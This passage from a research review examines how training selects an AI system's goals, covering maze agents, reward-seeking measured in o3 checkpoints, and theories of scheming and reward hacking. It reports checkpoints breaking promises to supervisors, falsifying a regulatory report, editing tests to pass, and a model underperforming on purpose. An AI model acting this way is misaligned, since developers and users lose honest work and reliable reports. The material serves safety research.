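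The fitted S accounts for the difference between the red cross and the red diamond. If the weights start at zero, training on a red cross assigns about a third of the value to red and two thirds to cross, while training on a red diamond assigns 56% to red and 44% to diamond.

Brown and Young compared the full model with four alternatives. "Memoryless" uses only the last training goal, and "simultaneous" treats both stages as if they had happened at once. "Diagonal" leaves out confusion between features. "Quadratic" is the diagonal version with extra terms for pairs of features, so the value of a red cross can differ from the sum of the values of red and cross.

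| Model | Loss, fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents only | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Quadratic | 0.161 | 0.201 | 85.6% |
| Diagonal | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 | no prediction |

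The last column again leaves out near-ties. When Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the full model's accuracy fell to 79.0%, so some of its success comes from predicting whether an agent will pursue anything. Overfitting is not a serious concern, since the loss rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when they held out a quarter of the pipelines at a time. A model fitted only to agents trained without distractors also predicted agents trained with distractors, with a loss of 0.154.

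Fitting a separate value for every feature to each agent's own choices shows how much the full model could still improve. This fit gives a loss of 0.125, the lowest possible for any model that adds up feature values. The full model, which uses only the agent's training history, closes 89% of the gap between the loss from giving every option an equal chance and this limit.

### Order matters less than expected

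On the same scale, the memoryless model covers 67% of the distance and the simultaneous model 88%. An agent's earlier goal clearly matters, but knowing which goal came first adds only about one percentage point, a small gain for a method built around the order of training. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain little of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet capture them fully.

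The worked example suggests why the gap is so small. Training on the red cross and the black cross simultaneously would give w = (1.33, 1.33, 2.67, 0). The shared feature is still stronger than after training on one goal alone, and the two colour features are still weaker. The simultaneous model reproduces most of the interaction between the two goals and misses only the advantage of the earlier colour. In this simplified setting, it makes the same prediction as the full model when the goals share no feature.

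The example also exaggerates the effect of order because it uses a 1/τ of 4, which makes the arithmetic easy. The fitted τ is 0.698, so 1/τ is about 1.43. With that value and everything else unchanged, the preference for the red plus falls from 73% to 59%.

The transfer test is the best evidence that the sequence matters. Order is irrelevant for an agent with one training stage, so the full, simultaneous and memoryless models should learn the same S from one-stage agents. Any difference in how well they then predict two-stage agents comes from how they treat the training history. In this test, the full model's loss is 8% lower than the simultaneous model's, compared with about 1% lower when both are fitted to all the data. When the data include two-stage agents, the simultaneous model can probably adjust S to partly compensate for ignoring the order of the stages.

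Brown and Young trained no agent for more than two stages, and longer pipelines would test the projection account more severely. If training alternated many times between the red cross and the black cross, the formula predicts that w would settle at the simultaneous solution and the preference for the first colour would disappear. Evron and colleagues prove that, in their linear models, if a solution fits every task, training on a new task never moves the weights farther from it.

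### What the model leaves out

They used one network architecture, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each pipeline with a single random seed. They argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes partly make up for not repeating runs. This is reasonable for averages, such as the overall strength of value persistence, but less so for individual agents, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse a maze agent's preference. Ritter and colleagues even saw a single classifier's shape preference fluctuate during training. A model given only the pipeline makes the same prediction for every seed, so some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Training several agents on each pipeline would show how much of the error comes from differences between seeds.

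Assuming that feature values add up also increases the loss. When Brown and Young gave each agent a separate value for each of the 24 objects, the loss fell from 0.125 to 0.092, which suggests that some agents respond to particular combinations of features. The quadratic model was meant to capture such combinations, but it did worse than the full model. However, it left out confusion between features to limit the number of parameters. The diagonal model also leaves this out, so it is a fairer comparison, and adding the quadratic terms to it reduced the loss from 0.177 to 0.161.

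The most restrictive requirement is that somebody must list the features in advance. Colour and shape were the obvious candidates here, because the researchers drew the objects and randomized their positions. The CoinRun agent learned to move right, which is not a feature of any object, so a model that described the coin by its colour and shape could not have predicted this. Brown and Young hope eventually to explain how multi-stage training shapes the values of frontier AI systems, for which nobody has a comparable list.

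## Reward-seeking in checkpoints of a language model

Nobody can list everything a frontier model might have learned to value, but one possibility is reward-seeking, which means aiming for a high score in training instead of what its users or developers want. During reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code. A model that knows how companies train AI could learn to aim for that score. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both aims produce the same answers, just as seeking the coin and running right produced the same play in standard CoinRun levels.

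An experimenter can separate the two aims by making the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's research blog, gives an example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray-looking block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

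A test like this is unreliable because a capable model may recognize it as a test and choose what it thinks the evaluator wants to see. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed what models believe about the grader before testing them. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour.

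### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The method starts with a choice that doesn't affect whether a program works. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or in a loop that adds one item at a time. The researchers also used the choices between single and double quotation marks and between catching errors and letting the program stop.

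They then pick two authorities, such as OpenAI's grader and OpenAI's leadership, and give them opposite preferences. The other authorities are the people who use coding assistants and, as a control, EU law, which has little relevance to coding. For each authority and preference, a language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the authority has that preference. In one document, an engineer reviewing a colleague's code explains that graders reward comprehensions. The documents never show an AI model acting on a preference, because the model being trained might simply imitate it.

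One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. A second copy trains on the reverse. Both then do coding tasks whose prompts mention neither preference, and the researchers compare how often they use comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the leadership prefers them

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −100. When averaging over tasks, the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 89% to 99% counts about six times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

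The second authority is essential because, when an earlier version of the documents described only one authority's preference, the models treated that preference as shared by others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions and inferred that the leadership wanted them too.

### Checking the method on known preferences

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. For example, when the documents put the grader in conflict with users, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions.

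The user-pleasing version was less convincing because, on three other sets of tasks, it sided slightly with the grader over users on average. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had moved towards users on all four sets. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence than the size of the gap in any single version.

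### The gap grows during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets involved a conflict, such as whether to disable a safety monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

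Averaged over all 14 sets, the grader's advantage over each of the other authorities grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, with an estimated probability that rounds to 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although users probably rose somewhat relative to EU law (0.980). But on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

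### Keeping or breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because a preference about quotation marks is harmless. In some documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty. In the others, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands that the task be finished at all costs.

The model then gets a coding task that it can complete only with a certain editing tool. To obtain the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers count how often it makes the promise and then breaks it.

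| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers fine-tuned it on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It largely stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. Its behaviour hardly changed when only the leadership demanded honesty.

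The early checkpoint broke the promise far less often than before with both sets of documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both checkpoints more honest, regardless of who wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model can avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a regulatory report, also produced a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

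In one hand-picked example, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. The checkpoint predicted that the grader would run tests and that an honest answer would fail them, then made the promise and broke it.

This looks like goal misgeneralization, but the study does not establish that the rewards in the o3 run were always correct. If some graders rewarded answers that the model could tell were unwanted, training directly taught it to satisfy the grader rather than give the intended answer, and part of the problem is reward misspecification.

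### Models that had learned to cheat

The reward was certainly faulty in the training of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to do this.

On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood separately reported that the training seemed to affect gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents never mention editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that both models learned something broader than a particular trick.

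The documents may also have weakened the behaviour that made these models useful for the comparison. After reading them, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the tests in only 2% of runs, the same rate as the ordinary model. It still got an impossible test to pass more often, 39% of the time compared with 16%.

### Belief, instruction or memory

Fine-tuning on the documents may install something more like an instruction than a belief. Many of the documents are full of rules, and one presents double quotation marks as mandatory in every line of code OpenAI's models produce. In one run, a cheating model called the grader's preference "instructions" and raised the possibility that it was a red herring. Højmark and colleagues found no other clear sign of doubt in about 80,000 samples, but they could detect doubt only when a model expressed it in words.

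But obedience to the documents does not explain the main result. Each copy reads the same amount of text about both authorities, and in the published samples the leadership's wishes are worded more like orders than the grader's are. Simply doing what the documents say would not lead a model to favour the grader, or to favour it more as training went on.

Selective memory is harder to rule out, because the planted preferences that all the checkpoints mentioned in their reasoning were almost exclusively the grader's. The late checkpoint mentioned planted preferences more often than the early one. In one example, it used single quotation marks because the grader liked them and never recalled that the leadership wanted double ones. As with the maze agent that walks past the cheese, this choice alone doesn't prove that the checkpoint preferred to satisfy the grader over the leadership.

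Højmark and colleagues reply that the checkpoints could recall both preferences when asked directly, and that later checkpoints were not systematically better at this. They also repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The grader's advantage still grew, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added sets of tasks. The filter also doesn't require the model to have recalled both preferences.

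The researchers also argue that what a model remembers depends on whom it tries to please. The leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b correctly recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time after reading about both authorities, but every time after reading only the documents about EU law. On this view, forgetting the other side is part of how reward-seeking works. That is reasonable, but a model that forgets what its developers want is not knowingly defying them. The promise test is better evidence of defiance, because the researchers report that the late checkpoint's reasoning often made the choice explicit.

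### Wanting approval or respecting authority

A model might also follow the grader because it treats the grader as representing OpenAI. The company trains its models to rank some sources of instructions above others, and the grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b often gave this ranking as a reason to satisfy the grader. But the o3 checkpoints tended to side with the grader even over OpenAI's leadership, which should rank higher. Redwood's training also increased the grader gap by rewarding passed tests, without teaching the model whom to obey.

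Another possibility is that graders are more closely associated with programming than executives or lawmakers are, so a model that reasons more about code also reasons more about graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not done so. They note that the gap also grew on tasks about ethical conflicts. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since those tasks still required the model to write code.

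Even if a model wants approval, the test can't show why. In a follow-up, *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, the researchers acknowledge that all their results fit both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal. They think the first explanation probably fits current models better. They propose telling the two apart by changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

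### One training run

All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model. Højmark and colleagues consider it indicative of other runs but concede that different training setups could produce different results. The probabilities they report cover sampling error in the tests, not variation between training runs. The tasks were also mostly short and simple. The original gpt-oss-120b also leaned towards the grader, so the lean is not confined to unfinished models, but this result doesn't show whether it grew during training.

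The researchers also fine-tuned only one copy for each setting. To see how much this matters, they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model with an earlier version of the method. The rate of comprehensions varied only between 82% and 86%, but any two of the five copies shared more than 80% of their documents.

The result also depends on the method. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead, the grader gap did not consistently grow. With the preferences in the system or developer message, it was larger at the early checkpoint. They suggest this is because the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested and was less responsive to instructions in general, but they admit that these results would look much the same whether or not reward-seeking had increased. They prefer the document method partly because it produced the increase they expected,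 and they had revised the documents and training extensively to get reliable results. A replication on another company's training run would therefore be more persuasive than further tests of the same checkpoints.

Fine-tuning also produces a new model, but the conclusions are about the original. In the follow-up, the researchers say that they never compared the two on a broad range of unrelated prompts. They also describe a case where Kimi K2.5 learned the wrong lesson from the documents, which were meant to convince it that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. It sometimes concluded that it had already lost them, and did badly on purpose because it thought it wasn't capable of doing well.

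A reader asked whether the method works only because companies do not yet use it in training, so models have not learned to distrust their training text. One of the researchers agreed that this helps and thought even current models could probably learn to detect planted facts. More capable models might do so without special training, because false information would be less consistent with the rest of what they have learned.

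## Theories of which goal training selects

Brown and Young's method predicts a maze agent's preferences, but only from a predefined list of colours and shapes. Researchers have proposed more general theories of why training produces one goal rather than another that earns the same reward. Some focus on properties of the goal, such as how simple it is, and others on the training, such as how varied it is or what the model tends to do at the start.

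### Simple and frequent proxies

Langosco and colleagues conjecture that training favours a proxy when it is simpler to learn than the intended goal, or denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often. They use simplicity to explain why the CoinRun agent runs right, and density to help explain why the keys-and-chests agent collects useless keys.

There is hardly any evidence for the density half of the explanation. In the training mazes, an agent that plays well picks up one key for every chest it opens, so keys are a more frequent target only while the agent is unskilled and leaves some keys unused. The preference for keys may form at that stage. To test this, a researcher would have to vary how often the agent comes across keys without changing how useful they are. The later version of the game varied the mix of keys and chests, which changes both.

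The experiments on colour and shape are a better test of the part about simplicity, because an object's colour and shape are visible at the same time, so neither is denser than the other.

| Experiment | Networks | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Maze agent trained on a yellow line | Colour |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | More than 1,000 agents in a small maze | Colour or shape, depending on the line's colour and the random seed |
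| Brown and Young | 298 agents in another small maze | Mostly shape |
| Ritter and colleagues | 15 image classifiers | Shape, by varying margins |
| *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* | Classifiers of three architectures | Colour |

If colour is simpler than shape because pixel values give it directly, the results from Brown and Young and from Ritter and colleagues count against the conjecture that networks prefer simpler features. Shape may have been simpler in those images, but the conjecture predicts nothing unless simplicity can be judged before seeing which feature networks prefer. Brown and Young's results also suggest that "colour" and "shape" are too broad to rank by simplicity. Their agents generalized mainly by shape after training on a red cross and mainly by colour after training on a red diamond, although the red was the same.

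Learning speed would be an independent measure of simplicity. A researcher could train some agents in mazes where only colour identifies the goal and others in mazes where only shape does, and see which group learns sooner. The conjecture would then predict which feature a third group prefers after training in mazes where both identify the goal.

The closest existing test comes from the cheese-on-a-dish gridworld, where ordinary training became much less robust when the researchers marked the dish in six input grids instead of one. The reward was the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from making the proxy easier to detect. This supports the conjecture if "simple" means easy for the network to detect, but it provides little evidence about whether training favors a simple rule over a complicated one.

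### Measuring complexity from the regret landscape

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of complexity that does not depend on intuition about features. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the tradeoff between a network's accuracy and its complexity changes as the amount of data grows.

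The measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near any trained solution, other settings of the network's weights work almost as well. The volume of nearby settings with at most ε of extra regret shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. Halving ε therefore halves the volume when λ = 1 and divides it by 1,024 when λ = 10. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that few of its weights need precise values.

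Elliott and colleagues analyse an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all possible weight settings, and gives less to those with high regret. The belief in a solution depends on its regret and on how much volume surrounds it. Leaving out smaller terms and a constant that scales the regret, the learner concentrates on the solution with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n

where G is the solution's regret in training and n is the number of episodes. The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner starts with simple policies that have high regret and moves to complex policies that have low regret.

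Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corner-seeking policy has λ = 10 and an average regret of 0.05, while a cheese-seeking policy has λ = 20 and no regret. The learner then switches from the corner to the cheese after about 1,460 episodes. If corrective levels are ten times rarer, the average regret falls to 0.005 and the switch comes after about 19,800 episodes, nearly 14 times as many. If the cheese is always in the corner, both policies have zero regret and the learner keeps the simpler one however long training lasts. This fits CoinRun, where an agent trained for ten times as long as the original still ran past the coin.

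To test the predicted sequence, Elliott and colleagues trained a network in a gridworld where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. In the first phase, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. In the second phase, it moved reliably towards the top left, passing through the cheese where it could. In the third phase, it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply while the estimate of λ rose sharply, a pattern the researchers call "opposing staircases".

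In the second phase, the agent showed the behaviour that earlier maze experiments identified as goal misgeneralization, even though about two thirds of the episodes placed the cheese at random. The agent later stopped going to the corner because doing so still reduced its reward. An agent's goal can therefore depend on when training stops, and a designer who sees returns level off might stop too soon.

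The experiment confirms the sequence in one simple environment. Ordinary training adjusts a single set of weights and does not maintain beliefs over all possible sets, so Elliott and colleagues treat their learner as a partial model of the real process. They also estimated λ for policies that training had already produced, but predicting which policy training will select would require knowing the λ of rival policies in advance.

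At these transitions, the drop in regret already shows that something has changed. The coefficient λ would be more useful where two policies have the same regret. In principle it can tell them apart even on states where both act perfectly, because it depends on how regret changes when the weights move slightly, and two networks that behave the same way can differ in how far their weights can move before regret rises. If λ changed while regret did not, researchers would have a sign that the network had found another way to solve its training levels, but they would still have to work out what its new goal was.

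### Motivations that cause their own reinforcement

A maze agent starts from random weights, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with an understanding of tests, graders and companies. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to predict what will motivate such a system. They treat its decisions as the combined effect of many cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. Like the intentional stance, this definition describes behaviour without making a claim about the mechanism.

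The central idea is that a motivation gains influence if training reinforces the behaviour it causes. To estimate how much influence a motivation will gain, a researcher draws a causal graph. For a coding agent, the graph might run from the code it writes to the tests passed and the reward model's score, then to the total reward, and finally to the motivation's influence after deployment. On this theory, any motivation whose pursuit raises the reward will gain influence.

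Training can reinforce a motivation even if its object has no effect on training. Suppose a model's goal is a high number in the log file that records its rewards. While passing tests is the best way to get one, training reinforces this motivation as strongly as it would a desire for the reward itself. If the model learns to edit the log directly, and the edit does not change the reward used in training, then training no longer reinforces the motivation. Whether training reinforces a motivation can therefore depend on what the model is able to do.

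Three kinds of motivation do equally well in this graph. A reward-seeker wants the reward, or something closely tied to it. A schemer wants some long-term outcome and seeks reward to keep its influence until deployment. A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives that together produce high reward in the training environments. The intended motivation does as well as these only if the reward is correct. If the graders sometimes reward an answer that the developers would not want, a model that always does what the developers want earns slightly less reward.

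Which of these a model has cannot be determined from observed behaviour alone. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could hardcode the answers to its tests but holds back because it expects a grader to notice. The model behaves as intended but is still reward-seeking. Conversely, a well-known agent in a boat-racing game exploited its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of a grader.

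Since all these motivations fit the training equally well, the outcome depends on priors, the tendencies that make some solutions more likely than others before the reward has any effect. Redwood Research notes that reward-seekers and schemers are both simple in that a single goal covers every situation. But a schemer also needs a reasoning step that would make it abandon reward whenever reward no longer served its long-term goal. If the model never uses that step during training, it may lose the step and become a reward-seeker. An argument in favor of schemers is that far more long-term goals could lead to scheming than there are ways to be a reward-seeker. Critics answer that the number of possible goals matters only if there is some reason to think training is about equally likely to find each of them.

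Which goal training selects also depends on sampling. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward only evaluates motivations that the model reaches through exploration. A motivation that never influences the answers a model generates in training cannot be reinforced, however much reward it would have earned.

The behavioral selection model lists candidate goals for researchers to check, but it is compatible with almost any result until somebody specifies the priors. Some candidates would lead to different behavior outside ordinary training. For example, developers could credibly offer a model high reward for a harmful act. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while a model that wanted to preserve its influence would refuse.

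Mallen later clarified that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI system's motivations. A system that thinks about what it wants could change its aims in ways that reward did not select for. He also expects motivations to change during deployment as systems become better at remembering, communicating and controlling their own learning. The model may therefore be more useful for the near future than for the systems that worry its authors most.

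### How the starting point can decide

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* puts one of these priors into numbers. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, considers a model that chooses among a few kinds of answer. Each kind i has a score θᵢ, and a higher score gives it a higher probability πᵢ. Each training step changes the score by

Δθᵢ = η × πᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the reward for that kind of answer, r̄ is the model's current average reward and η is the step size. An answer therefore gains from being better than average and from being common, since a model practises what it already does.

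In one of Geodesic's examples, the model can fail a task, solve it faithfully or hack it, meaning that it gets the reward without really doing the work. Faithful attempts succeed 80% of the time and hacking always works. Suppose the model starts by failing in 90% of attempts, with 8% faithful and 2% hacking. The average reward is then 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.084. With η = 1, the changes are:

| Kind of answer | Reward | Probability at the start | Change in score | Probability later | Change in score |
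|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 90% | −0.076 | 1% | −0.0080 |
| Faithful | 0.8 | 8% | +0.057 | 96.5% | +0.0029 |
| Hacking | 1 | 2% | +0.018 | 2.5% | +0.0051 |

At the start, the score for faithful answers rises three times as fast as the score for hacking, because faithful answers are four times as common. Repeating the calculation in small steps gives values close to those in the later column, where the model is almost always faithful. By then the average reward is 0.797, so faithful answers are barely better than average, and the score for hacking rises faster even though hacking is rare. In this toy model, enough training always leads to the answer with the highest reward, so a good starting point only delays hacking.

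When two options earn exactly the same reward, their starting probabilities have a permanent effect. Suppose a model completes tasks from an aligned motive 6% of the time and from a misaligned motive 4% of the time, fails otherwise, and gets a reward of 1 for any success. The first change is 0.054 for the aligned motive and 0.036 for the misaligned one, so the gap between them widens. Geodesic proves that the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing as long as failure remains possible. If the percentages were swapped, the misaligned motive would dominate, but the model's record of successes and failures in training would be identical. The difference would appear only in situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

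Real training estimates these changes from a limited number of sampled answers. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded answers started at equal probability, but which one came to dominate often differed between runs, especially with small batches and large steps. Whichever answer came up more often in the first few samples gained an advantage and kept it. This may be one reason maze agents that differ only in their random seed can end up with opposite preferences, although the seed also changes an agent's initial weights.

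Geodesic stresses that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. It points to an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues built language models with mixtures of behaviours and found that reinforcement learning could produce similar dynamics. They chose those mixtures deliberately, so it is still unclear how much the starting point matters in a commercial training run.

### More varied training and reward-seeking

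A motive that is rare at the start could still win if it helps in many different tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, explores this with a model in which an AI system either reasons about how to get reward or relies on habits learned for the task at hand. Its expected reward in one environment is

J = pR + (1 − p)L

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, R is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it relies on local habits. Training raises p when R is greater than L. It also improves each skill, faster the more the system uses it.

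With p = 0.001, R = 0.8 and L = 0.4, the expected reward is 0.4004, so reasoning about reward adds almost nothing at first. The system practises its local habits in the other 99.9% of attempts. If those habits come to earn a reward of 0.8 before p has grown much, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes common only if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves fast enough to gain one.

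Adding environments favors reward-seeking over local habits if thinking about the grader carries over from one task to another and local habits do not. Every new task then adds to the growth of reward-seeking, while each local habit still has to develop separately. *Physics of RL* calculates the critical diversity, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. Each tenfold reduction in p, the initial probability of reward-seeking, increases this number by about the same factor. The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their similarity, starting skills and ease of learning.

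The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The scaling law assumes that reward-seeking helps on average from the start and that it transfers at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that improvement in one never helps the other, which is probably unrealistic, according to the post itself. Many abilities unrelated to graders also transfer widely, and one reader gave arithmetic as an example. The same reader objected that the model ignores how hard a skill is to learn, and that reward-seeking should not spread if it only relies on local skill in every environment.

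Nobody has yet tested the scaling law on language models by varying the number of environments. *Physics of RL* proposes giving models a known advantage when they reason about reward, training them on increasingly large sets of environments, and checking whether a smaller initial tendency to reason this way is then enough for training to select reward-seeking. The rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is compatible with the theory, but they followed a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate their result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two runs differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what role the variety of environments played.

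### Tracking what training selects

Researchers can also measure selection during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team verified it on several models and training set-ups. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

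Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, approach the same problem with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The second term is zero for a trait visible in the answer itself, but it can be nonzero if researchers measure the trait inside the network, where the score of a given answer can change. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.95) = 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises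 to 24%.

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any training method. Soubki and colleagues find that it closely matches the changes they observe in language models, which confirms that they can estimate its terms from samples. They acknowledge that it accounts for changes between checkpoints but does not forecast them. Their closest result to a forecast concerns 15 features inside a small model that they trained on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and features associated with wrong answers generally became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving.

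Their other experiment on language models also tests for goal misgeneralization, though they do not present it that way. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, but the model earned reward only for answering correctly. They varied how often the suggestion was right. To measure its influence, they gave the model new questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the model's answer.

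When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it ignored them. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess.

In the 50% condition, half the training questions contradicted the proxy, many times the share that corrected the agents in CoinRun and the mazes. The model still followed suggestions, probably because doing so takes no skill and immediately earns an average reward of 0.5, whereas the model has to get better at arithmetic before calculating earns more. In Geodesic's equation, the easier option likewise grows first because it succeeds more often. Calculating every answer correctly would earn 1, so the equation also implies that longer training could eventually have favoured arithmetic, if the model could learn it and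 still tried it often enough. The runs lasted only 100 updates, too few to test this.

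## How the experiments decide what an agent's goal is

To test a theory of which goal training selects, researchers need a way to determine which goal an agent has. In most experiments so far, they changed something about the agent's situation and counted what it did. This table compares the experiments as ways of measuring an agent's goal.

| Environment | What changed | What the researchers counted | Baseline | Trained agents | Rival explanation excluded |
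|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Position of the coin | Levels where the agent reached the end without the coin | An agent that cannot see the coin | Several seeds, number not stated | The agent seeks the end wall |
| Maze with cheese in a 5 × 5 region | Position of the cheese | Mazes where the agent reached the cheese | None | 1 in detail, 14 in outline | The agent cannot detect the cheese |
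| Maze with a yellow line | Colour and shape of the objects | Object reached first | None | Several seeds, number not stated | None |
| Small maze with coloured lines | Colour and shape of the objects | Object reached first, episode length | An invisible object | 100 or more per experiment | A general preference for colour |
| Small maze with one or two training goals | Two objects instead of one goal | Object reached first, or neither | Equal chances | 298, one seed each | Erratic choices |
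| Keys and chests | Ratio of keys to chests | Average return | None | Several seeds, number not stated | None |
| Monsters and shields | Length of the episode | Shields and apples collected | A random agent | 8 of 10 seeds per length | Long episodes are too difficult |
| Trees | Number of trees, through the agent's own chopping | Affinity for trees | Random and greedy policies | One main run, similar results with other seeds | None |
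| Coloured spheres | The partner's route | Total reward | A partner that moves at random | 1 | The agent has lost its skill |
| Arithmetic with unknowns | Number of unknown values | Unnecessary questions | Number of questions needed | 1 language model | The model always asks two questions |
| Pong | Movement of the opponent | Game score | A random agent | Six kinds of agent | The new version is harder to learn |
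| Coding tasks for o3 | Beliefs about the grader | Style of the code | An authority with the opposite preference | 4 checkpoints of one run | The model simply obeys the documents |

For their arithmetic test, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknown values, which the model was supposed to ask for before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, so it had not simply learned to ask two questions. When there were no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?". Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

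Langosco and colleagues present the goals they attribute to their agents as hypotheses, and say that other goals might explain the same behaviour. They argue that the existence of a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. It is enough to show that training failed to produce the intended goal, but predicting what the agent will do in a third kind of level would require knowing which proxy it learned.

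### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from an agent's behaviour which reward it is maximizing, but more than one reward always fits the behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two sources of this ambiguity.

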